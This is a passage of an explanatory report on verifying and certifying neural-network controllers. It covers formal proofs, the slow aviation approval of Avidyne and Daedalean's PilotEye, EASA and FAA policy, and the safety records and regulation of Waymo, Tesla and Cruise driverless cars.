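To check the first property, the solver searched for an input that met the description but led the network to give "clear of conflict" the best score. It ruled out every possibility, so no such input exists.

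For this property, Katz and colleagues defined "close" as 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with each aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. The proof rules out an absurd output only in this narrow case, and it does not show that the network would advise a turn while there was still time to make one.

Solvers have become much faster. In recent yearly competitions, the best ones have solved almost all of 186 verification problems about the ACAS Xu networks within about two minutes each. They can also check some networks with millions of weights, although usually only for small changes to a given input.

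Compressing the original table into a neural network introduced errors that proofs of selected properties could miss. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called a Safety Net, which combines the network with stored table values for the inputs it would get wrong. The combined system reproduces the table exactly and still needs less memory than the table does.

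### From one output to a whole flight

Because each command affects the network's next input, a solver needs a mathematical model of the machine as well to prove that a whole flight is safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, calculate the machine's next state from its current state *x* as

*x* + (*F*(*x*) + *Bu*(*x*) + *ε*)*δ*

where *F* describes how the machine moves by itself, *u* is the network's command, *B* is the effect of that command, *ε* is a disturbance such as wind and *δ* is the length of the time step. The solver starts with a set of possible states and calculates a slightly larger set that must contain every possible next state. It repeats this for each step and checks that the machine reaches its goal and never enters a dangerous state.

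The extra margin compounds, so if each step makes the set 10% too wide, it is 117 times too wide after 50 steps. The solver may then report a danger the real machine could never encounter. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the margin but takes much more computing. Dividing each state variable's range into ten gives 1,000 pieces for three variables and a trillion for twelve.

Solvers have verified controllers of modest size. In one standard test, a controller with about 200 neurons must bring a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables to a set height within five seconds, and several solvers have proved that it does. Akinwande and colleagues report that their method, which tightens the limits on the network and the machine's motion together, significantly improves on earlier ones. Even so, they say existing solvers cannot handle the network sizes and dynamics found in real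 autonomous systems. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, also find exact verification hard to extend to deeper networks and machines with many state variables.

### Proofs without a time limit

Some proofs avoid calculating each step. To show that a controller will bring a machine to rest at a target, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If this quantity always falls while the controller is running, the machine must move towards the target.

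*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies this to a simulated magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables. A solver confirmed that the required conditions hold throughout a chosen region, which guarantees that the ball settles at the right height if it starts close enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for control engineers on checking such conditions with alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading network solver.

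Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vancomycert* that when a neural network controller chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys. Every 12 hours, the network receives the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then selects a dose.

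The proof depends on a condition that the network must meet at each dose. If the current concentration is *c*, a dose *D* raises it by at most *kD*, and the limit is *C*, the network must always choose a dose for which

*c* + *kD* ≤ *C*

If the limit is 20 units, the concentration is 14 and every 100 mg adds at most 0.8, the network may give no more than 750 mg. If every dose meets this condition, the concentration is still below the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies to that dose, however long the treatment lasts. A solver called Marabou checks that the network meets the condition. Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, confirms that meeting it keeps the concentration below the limit. Rocq takes Marabou's result as an assumption, so an assessor has to trust both programs.

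A network that never gave any antibiotic would also satisfy this property, and the infection could kill the patient. The proof also depends on the model of the patient. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single container and use an equation for a swallowed dose, but hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it.

### Using AI to write the proofs

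Machine learning already supplies part of some proofs. Harapanahalli and Coogan train a controller together with a measure of distance under which any two paths of the machine move closer together. The measure plays a role similar to a Lyapunov function. The training does not have to be trusted, because a separate calculation checks that the measure has the required property.

A language model could write the proof steps for Rocq in the same way. Rocq would reject a faulty step whoever wrote it, so an assessor would not have to trust the language model. This could make proofs much cheaper, which would be valuable in aviation, where specialist labour accounts for much of the cost of approval. But Rocq checks only whether the conclusion follows from the definitions it receives, not whether those definitions match the real situation. For example, it would accept a valid proof about a swallowed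 dose even if the patient received the drug through a drip.

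## Approving machine learning in aviation: applications, standards and delays

PilotEye is a camera system for small aircraft in which a neural network spots other aircraft and alerts the pilot. It doesn't control the aircraft, so it should be far easier to approve than the networks that NASA flew on the F-15. The American avionics company Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021 and hoped to receive it in 2023. By December 2026 nobody had announced an approval.

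The FAA has approved several aircraft that can land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated, using software that engineers wrote by hand. Regulators will evidently accept a great deal of automation in small aircraft, but they have not yet found anyone's evidence for a trained network sufficient.

### How PilotEye works

Three cameras, one pointing forward and one to each side, together cover 220 degrees. Aerospace Testing International reported in 2023 that the system could detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, at 2 miles and a small drone at a few hundred yards. If two Cessnas approach head-on at 120 knots each, detection at 2 miles gives the pilot about 26 seconds before they meet. Most existing traffic displays depend on radio signals from the other aircraft, so they miss birds, balloons and any glider or drone that does not transmit.

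Daedalean, EASA's partner in developing the W-shaped process, supplies the neural network. Its founder, Luuk van Dijk, told AIN (2024) that the AI is used for recognition, such as telling a runway from a road, and is not needed for making decisions. Daedalean freezes the weights before installation.

By 2023 Daedalean had recorded about 500 hours of video, with 7,000 encounters between its own aircraft and another one. These gave it 1.2 million images, or about 170 per encounter. Images from one encounter look much alike, so the number of encounters is a better measure of independent evidence. Even if Daedalean had kept all 7,000 encounters for testing and the network had missed no aircraft, the rule of three would support only a claim that it misses fewer than one aircraft in 2,300. That would be far from good enough for a flight control, but the network could still help pilots, who often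 fail to see other aircraft at all.

Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate, and the FAA and EASA are reviewing the application concurrently. Avidyne is responsible for most of the hardware and Daedalean for the algorithms and software. They are aiming for design assurance level C, the highest at which EASA currently accepts machine learning. Daedalean hopes to reach higher levels later by adding more verification. According to its *Behind the Scenes*, the company has to track every piece of training and test data from its source through labelling to its final use. Its testers also run hundreds of scenarios with different weather, positions and speeds, using real and simulated video.

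Avidyne also meant to connect PilotEye to an autopilot eventually, so that the aircraft could avoid a collision by itself. The network would still be a sensor, but the pilot's eyes would no longer be the main check on it. Daedalean has flown a similar system. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) describes a 70-nautical-mile helicopter flight without satellite navigation, in which the company's camera system determined the aircraft's position from the ground below and sent it to a flight management system linked to the autopilot.

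### Four years of missed dates

In July 2022 Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, expected approval in 2023, according to AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022). In May 2023 he kept to that target but warned that the system's novelty put that date at risk. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* gives Daedalean's next estimate as the end of 2024 or early 2025. In November 2024 Daedalean still thought it was on track for the end of that year. By the middle of 2025 it was aiming for the end of 2025.

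Daedalean's November 2024 prediction of approval within two months was unrealistic, because the audit of its verification work was still more than six months away. Regulators usually audit airborne software in four stages, covering the plans, the development, the verification and the finished product. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* reports that Daedalean had completed the first two by June 2025, after several week-long visits from both agencies. The third was to begin that summer, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*. Neural networks differ most from ordinary software at this verification stage, so the company had more work left than two completed stages out of four would suggest.

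Destinus, a European maker of drones and missiles, bought Daedalean before the work was finished. It agreed to the purchase in August 2025 and completed it in January 2026 for about $225 million. Destinus (2026) said that Daedalean's team would continue to support civil aviation, but most of the uses it listed were military, including navigation without satellites, seekers for interceptors and cruise missiles, and drone swarms. It put Daedalean's former chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, in charge of military programmes. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) had already reported that uncrewed aircraft would take priority.

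The purchase announcement calls Daedalean's technology "certified", but neither company has announced a certificate for PilotEye or said that it has stopped seeking one. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still included PilotEye among AI products for light aircraft in September 2026. The application is most likely open but moving slowly. A defence company has less reason to finish it, because the armed forces approve their own equipment and will buy the technology without an FAA certificate.

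Daedalean also has a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, for which it applied directly to EASA. AIN's *AI and Sensors Set To Boost Situational Awareness* (2025) reports that, according to the company, both agencies were willing to treat it as a test case for machine learning. It depends on the same team as PilotEye, so it offers little protection if PilotEye fails.

### EASA's roadmaps and rules

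In its first AI roadmap, in February 2020, EASA expected to approve the first AI system in 2025 and thought autonomous airliners might follow from about 2035. The second roadmap, in May 2023, kept the 2025 date and, according to AIN, gave a range of 2035 to 2050 for fully autonomous aircraft. The 2025 target has passed with no announced approval, though EASA has kept producing guidance at a fairly steady rate.

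| Date | EASA document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | First roadmap | Plan and target years |
| December 2021 | First concept paper | AI that assists a person (level 1) |
| May 2023 | Second roadmap | Revised plan and target years |
| March 2024 | Concept paper, issue 2 | Adds AI that acts under human oversight (level 2) |
| November 2025 | First rule proposal | General requirements for levels 1 and 2 |
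| June 2026 | Concept paper, draft of issue 3 | Adds advanced automation (level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

Avidyne applied in the same month that EASA published its first guidance, so the companies and the regulators were working out the method together. Cima and colleagues, whose work on the W-shaped process fed into that guidance, included staff of both EASA and Daedalean. This gave the agency practical knowledge it could not have got from a committee. However, the guidance has had one main test, by a company that helped write it. Gouverneur told AOPA that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before his company's project.

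The concept papers are not binding, but the rule proposal of November 2025 is meant to become so. EASA wrote it partly to bring aviation into line with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal sets common requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply them to particular fields such as aircraft design and airports. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal, which were due by March, or issued the second.

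The June 2026 draft matters more for learned controllers because it covers reinforcement learning and flight without a pilot watching. EASA took comments until 12 August and says it is the last paper its current roadmap requires. EASA issued its level 1 guidance almost four years before the rule proposal, and its level 2 guidance 20 months before. At those intervals, it would propose level 3 rules between early 2028 and mid-2030, and would then need more time to adopt them.

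An applicant doesn't have to wait for a general rule. The FAA approved digital engine controls one engine at a time for almost ten years before its rule on them took effect. A regulator can also approve neural networks case by case, but each agreement takes time to negotiate and helps the next applicant only if somebody publishes it.

### FAA policy

The FAA started with research, publishing a report with Daedalean in 2022 on a neural network that uses a camera to guide a light aircraft to a runway. Daedalean says the project aimed to find out whether the W-shaped process could meet the FAA's needs and whether such a system could serve as a backup to other navigation. The team flew 18 approaches on two flights in Florida. Even if all 18 succeeded, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in six, so the flights were a useful trial of the process but provided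 little evidence about reliability.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles but no target year for a first approval. It commits the agency to proceed in small steps and to use industry standards where it can, which ties general American policy to the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. Until that standard is ready, the FAA settles the terms with each applicant in documents called issue papers, which are usually confidential.

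Political pressure since then has favoured faster approval. Ryan (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to streamline approvals for new technologies and accelerate automated flight deck systems, with senior officials reviewing progress regularly. Holland & Knight (2026) describe bills in both houses of Congress that would simplify type certification for air taxis and similar aircraft. Neither the agreement nor the bills settle how much evidence is needed to approve a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, call the American and European policies complementary but different, so a company that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare some of its evidence twice.

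### ED-324/ARP6983

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. It published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a list of definitions in December 2024. The first ballot on the standard closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives the committee's next meeting as 7 December.

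Seven years is slow but not unusual, since the last revision of DO-178 took almost as long. Regulators then take time to recognise a published standard. The industry published DO-178C in December 2011, but the FAA did not recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance until July 2013. If ED-324 appeared at the end of 2026 and took as long to be recognised, applicants could rely on it from about the middle of 2028.

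The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze, and only up to level C. Applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment requires level A or B. These limits suit PilotEye but exclude any learned controller in an airliner's primary flight controls, and any controller trained by reinforcement learning, whatever its level. A network trained to imitate recorded commands could qualify if its failure would be no worse than major.

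The second issue of the standard is meant to cover reinforcement learning. The committee first plans to study the gaps in the standard, and EUROCAE expects that study on 30 June 2027. Someone then has to write the new text, ballot it and answer the comments, which took a long time for the first issue. Two supporting documents for the first issue are also due in June 2027. One contains worked examples, and in 2025 the committee expected to publish it a year earlier than that. The delay will probably affect small companies more than large ones, which had people on the committee.

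### Garmin's emergency landing system

Garmin announced its Autoland system in October 2019, and the FAA approved it for a single-engine Piper in May 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It compares the airports within range by runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, flies to the best one, reports its actions to air traffic control by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

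This is far more authority than PilotEye would have, yet engineers could write a requirement for every step. Satellite navigation supplies the position and a database supplies the runways, so the software never has to recognise anything in an image. Reviewers can trace the choice of airport to a list of rules, and testers can check each rule. Stephane Fymat of Honeywell told a technical meeting on autonomous aircraft that autonomous machines can be perfectly deterministic, which makes them easier to certify. By 2024 several companies were converting Cessna cargo aircraft to fly without a pilot on board, and AIN found that they relied on improved autopilots and remote piloting instead of AI.

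Autoland was also easier to approve because it normally takes over when the pilot is unable to fly, so even an imperfect landing is much better than the alternative. Garmin mainly had to convince the FAA that the system would not mistakenly take over from a healthy pilot, who can switch it off. A learned controller that flew every day alongside a capable pilot would be compared with that pilot, so it would not get the same allowance for imperfect landings.

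Autoland then spread to other small aircraft. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure and the system landed it near Denver. The operator said that the two pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. Foreign approval of aircraft with Autoland could still be slow. Epic Aircraft (2025) announced FAA approval for a turboprop with Autoland in July 2025, and Epic Aircraft (2026) announced EASA approval a year later.

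### What changed after the 737 MAX crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated a malfunction of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds. It had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff responsible did not know this. Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, as American law allows.

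Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner makers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA and report changes to them. The FAA must examine the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets a company's employees approve a critical design feature. It also approves the employees who do this work, and the act bars their managers from pressuring them.

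Approvals became much slower, only partly because of the law. The first version of the 737 MAX took 13 months from first flight to approval. The smallest version, the MAX 7, first flew in March 2018 and was still unapproved at the end of 2025. Part of the delay came from Boeing having to redesign an engine de-icing system that could overheat. Under the old arrangements, the FAA might have approved the aircraft first and dealt with the fault later.

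This history is a weak explanation for PilotEye's delay. The law's strictest provisions concern airliners, and Avidyne applied a year after the law passed, when its terms were known. The history would matter much more for a learned controller on an airliner. Its maker would probably want to assume that the pilots would notice a bad command and take over, and the FAA now has to check that kind of assumption itself. EASA also reviewed the MAX independently before letting it fly again, so a maker can't count on one agency accepting the other's judgment.

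### Weighing the causes of delay

Avidyne's Vantage 12, a pair of new display screens for older Cirrus aircraft, is the best available check on how much of PilotEye's delay comes from the neural network. In the same July 2022 interview, Schwinn expected the FAA to approve the Vantage 12 by the end of that year. "It shouldn't be a difficult certification process," he said. The approval came in July 2025 (AIN, *FAA Certifies Avidyne Vantage 12 Display System for Cirrus Aircraft*, 2025), about 31 months late. PilotEye, which he expected by the end of 2023, was about 35 months late in December 2026.

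Judging by that comparison, most of the delay so far could have happened to any Avidyne product. Schwinn said parts shortages had held up other work by forcing the company to redesign hardware and change the software to match. Two products from one company are weak evidence, however, and the comparison will look worse for machine learning the longer PilotEye remains unapproved. New aircraft without learned controllers are also late. Bell's 525 helicopter is years behind its first target date, and FLYING Magazine's *U.K. Air Taxi Leader Delays Certification to 2029* reports that Vertical Aerospace has delayed its electric air taxi, citing the rigour of certifying a new class of aircraft.

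The applicants were not ready when they said they were. In May 2023 Schwinn hoped for approval within the year, although he did not expect a finished system until the middle of the year. Gouverneur said in the summer of 2025 that his company was still flying across Europe and the United States to collect data and test the system in different landscapes. Small companies also have reason to announce early dates, because investors and customers may leave if approval seems far away.

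Missing standards explain the industry's delays more convincingly than they explain PilotEye's. PilotEye had EASA's guidance from the start, and Daedalean knew it better than anyone. But the companies still had to agree with two regulators on what each document should contain, and they completed only two audits in three and a half years. A second applicant without Daedalean's connections would face the same work with less help. If the lack of a standard is holding others back, applications for level C systems should increase noticeably within a year or two of the standard's recognition. If they do not, the cost of collecting the data or the size of the market is probably the greater obstacle.

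Regulator staffing is the hardest cause of delay to judge from outside. The law passed after the MAX crashes gave the FAA more to check, and people who understand both neural networks and aircraft certification can earn more elsewhere. In the late 1970s the agency had a similar shortage of test pilots who understood digital controls. Yet in 2022 Schwinn said he was getting good support from both agencies, and the repeated week-long visits to Daedalean suggest the regulators gave the project unusual attention. They would find it difficult to give twenty applications the same attention at once, so staffing may matter more after the first approval.

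AI may shorten some of the certification work. Xcert AI, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA has said a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, so applicants could start using such tools well before regulators accept a network in flight. They could trace requirements, draft test plans and find gaps in the records, which now takes specialists years. They would not reduce the number of encounters Daedalean has to record to show how often its network misses an aircraft.

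## Learned controllers already in service on roads, in plants and in medicine

PilotEye is still awaiting approval, but about 4,000 Waymo cars already carry passengers in American cities without a human driver. Trained models do much of the driving in these cars and even more in Tesla's driver-assistance system, though Tesla's system requires a person to watch the road. Outside transport, a learned controller began running part of a Japanese chemical plant in 2022, and researchers have tested neural networks that dose insulin.

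No authority required any of these controllers to meet a safety target nearly as strict as an airliner's. Most entered service where controllers don't need advance approval, or where a person or a simpler machine can limit the harm the controller does.

### Learned and hand-written parts

The software in a self-driving car has to find the objects around the car, predict where they will go, choose a path and follow it. Neural networks took over finding objects in the 2010s and prediction soon afterwards. The car has a learned controller once a trained model also chooses the path.

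Waymo long relied on hand-written rules to choose its cars' paths. In 2018 its researchers trained a network called ChauffeurNet to copy 30 million examples of good driving. Copying was not enough, because small errors took the car into positions that the examples rarely covered, and the network had not learned how to recover. They improved it by adding artificial examples in which the car had been nudged off course, and by penalising collisions during training.

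By the end of 2025, Waymo was describing one large trained model that interprets sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it, an arrangement that resembles a learned controller with a run-time monitor. The cars also use detailed maps and can request advice from remote staff. Waymo has not published how often the checks reject a path, so outsiders can't tell how much of its safety record is due to the learned model.

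In early 2024, version 12 of Tesla's system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), replaced about 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network trained on millions of video clips. The network turns camera images into driving commands. Conventional programs still run the anti-lock brakes and stability control. The main protection against a bad command is the driver, and a cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

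### Eleven years to a driverless taxi

Google started testing self-driving cars on Californian roads in 2009, with a trained driver at the wheel. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years after the first road tests. That falls between the eight or nine years for digital engine control and the 16 for fly-by-wire.

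The 11 years are an imprecise measure of how long learned control took to be adopted, because Waymo's early cars used far more hand-written planning than its present ones. The company first won acceptance for a driverless service and later gave trained models more of the work. It could do this because no American authority has to approve each new version of the software.

The service has grown quickly since then. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with no driver in February 2023, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The total doubled every five months on average, though the latest doubling took about eight. Opening a new city is now routine too. Waymo began carrying invited passengers in Houston and Dallas in February 2026 and opened both services to everyone in August.

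Waymo already operates robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

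Only about one in 72,500 American cars and light trucks is a Waymo, and the share will rise to one in 14,500 if the company meets its target. Teslas with FSD are far more common, but their drivers remain responsible. Tesla also started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts its own crashes using the reports NHTSA requires, and takes the human rates from police records in the counties where it operates. It adjusts those rates because its cars spend more time in some districts than others. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,020 over 271.3 million miles. The totals in the table follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

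| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

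The count includes crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. That probably explains why rear-end collisions fell least, since careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

Waymo's three serious crashes are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true average is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at 8.8, Waymo would have 85% fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers.

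In its injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, and it raises the human rate to account for them. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which can lower the injury rate because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. The airbag figures are less sensitive to this and show the same 82% reduction, so empty cars cannot account for much of the result. Empty miles matter more to someone asking what happens when a person takes a Waymo instead of driving. If half of all miles were empty, the reduction per mile with a passenger would be about 64%.

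The choice of comparison is harder to correct. Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human figures include drunk and tired drivers and old cars with poor brakes. Those figures also cover only surface streets in cities with little snow, and are not adjusted for the time of day. Waymo reasonably argues that the existing mix of drivers is the right standard for judging its effect on road safety. A regulator who wants the car to match a competent, sober driver needs a different comparison, and nobody has good figures for how far such drivers travel.

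Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has almost covered Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is a serious fault even when nobody is hurt.

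Waymo chose the method and publishes the results, and its researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind them, but outsiders can download the data and match each crash to NHTSA's public records. No other learned controller has a comparable record, and airliner components have never had to be proven safe this way.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival until a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, as it was programmed to do after a minor crash. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

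The fallback was to pull over, which is the right response to many faults and collisions, but it depended on the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. A safety case that treated "stop at the side of the road" as a safe state would not have covered this hazard.

Cruise then failed to tell officials clearly about the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. Another state agency had allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour just 75 days earlier. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

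General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The authorities treated the accident as Cruise's failure rather than as evidence against driverless cars in general, and Waymo kept operating under similar permits.

### Self-certification and state permits

The federal standards to which American carmakers certify their vehicles barely cover driving decisions. In June 2026, for example, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive, but keeping the rules on stopping distance. NHTSA regards whether the car brakes at the right moment as a separate question, which the standard does not cover. Covington (2026), a law firm's survey of federal policy, describes three similar proposals on gear displays, windscreens and tyre labels.

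Waymo avoided most of this by using ordinary cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox, which builds a cabin with neither, needs an exemption before it can charge for rides. It applied in September 2025, and by the middle of 2026 NHTSA had only collected comments. Makers of driverless trucks ran into a smaller obstacle. Federal rules on warning signals for stopped trucks were written for trucks with a driver to handle them. Regulators refused the truck developer Aurora an exemption in 2024, but granted a temporary waiver in January 2026 after the company sued.

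US states decide whether a car may drive without a human. Arizona required very little when Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use, and a second agency regulates passenger service and fares. Waymo could not charge the general public for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix service opened. The permits explain only part of that gap, because San Francisco is also a harder place to drive.

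Tesla needed no approval for its supervised system in the United States. Customers there have had versions of it since the end of 2020, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. NHTSA acted afterwards. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could roll through stop signs, and in October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into Teslas that had run red lights. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a congressman has since asked NHTSA whether the cabin camera keeps drivers attentive, which matters because the driver is the system's fallback.

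Federal policy may become more systematic if Congress passes the SELF DRIVE Act, a pending bill that would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for driverless cars. In June 2026, however, the agency withdrew a proposal for a voluntary national programme, partly because companies had shown little interest in joining.

### The European decision on Tesla

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's system. It approved part of the system under UN Regulation 171, which covers supervised systems, and the rest under Article 39 of the European approval law, which lets one country provisionally accept a technology that the rules do not yet cover. The approval applies to a European version of the software, which RDW says is not comparable with the American one.

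Counting from the end of 2020, European drivers waited more than five years longer than Americans for Tesla's system. Prior approval delayed the learned controller by less than that, because the early American versions relied on hand-written planning. Tesla released the end-to-end network widely in March 2024, about two years before the Dutch approval, and RDW spent more than 18 months of that time examining the system.

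RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including over 1,000 test runs in conditions from busy city traffic to extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla documented its compliance with more than 400 requirements.

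By June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system, and RDW says there were no relevant incidents. Tesla counted three collisions on smaller roads over almost the same distance, according to Euronext's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, so RDW must not count some crashes as relevant. The distance is also short, since American drivers cover about six times as far for every death, and an attentive human was supposed to be correcting the system's mistakes in the Netherlands. RDW has therefore asked Tesla to report every month instead of every year.

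Other countries wanted more, though seven had followed the Dutch by October, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters investigation that found the safety evidence thinner than Tesla claims. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence because Tesla asked for the safety file to stay confidential. Critics also objected to a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In November RDW approved a change that cut the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h and cuts the braking distance from that speed by almost half.

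Approval throughout the European Union needs the support of 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, that together contain 65% of the population. The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a committee of national officials met twice after the Dutch approval without voting. The committee next meets on 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). A vote on the system, now renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, may take place then, according to *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a road safety group in Brussels.

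Twelve countries supported EU approval of Tesla's FSD in late November, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). France, which had refused the system in July, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*), which would bring the total to 13. The European Commission still requires further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi).

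### The UN regulation and China's rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive everywhere without a human. Neither Regulation 171 nor the narrower Regulation 157 covers such cars. The Star's *UN* (2024) reported that UN officials said the rules could be ready by mid-2026, so they kept to their schedule.

The rules prescribe no particular kind of software. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a maker must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After approval, the maker must keep monitoring and reporting on the cars, and each car must record safety data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a higher standard than Waymo's comparison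 with all human drivers. The assessor will have to decide what evidence can meet that standard.

UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates probably apply to different treaties. Members of one, including the European Union, Japan and Britain, recognise one another's type approvals, and new regulations under it usually take more than six months to enter into force. Members of the other, including the United States and China, only agree to begin turning the text into national law. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes that process, which Covington expects to be slow and uncertain in the United States.

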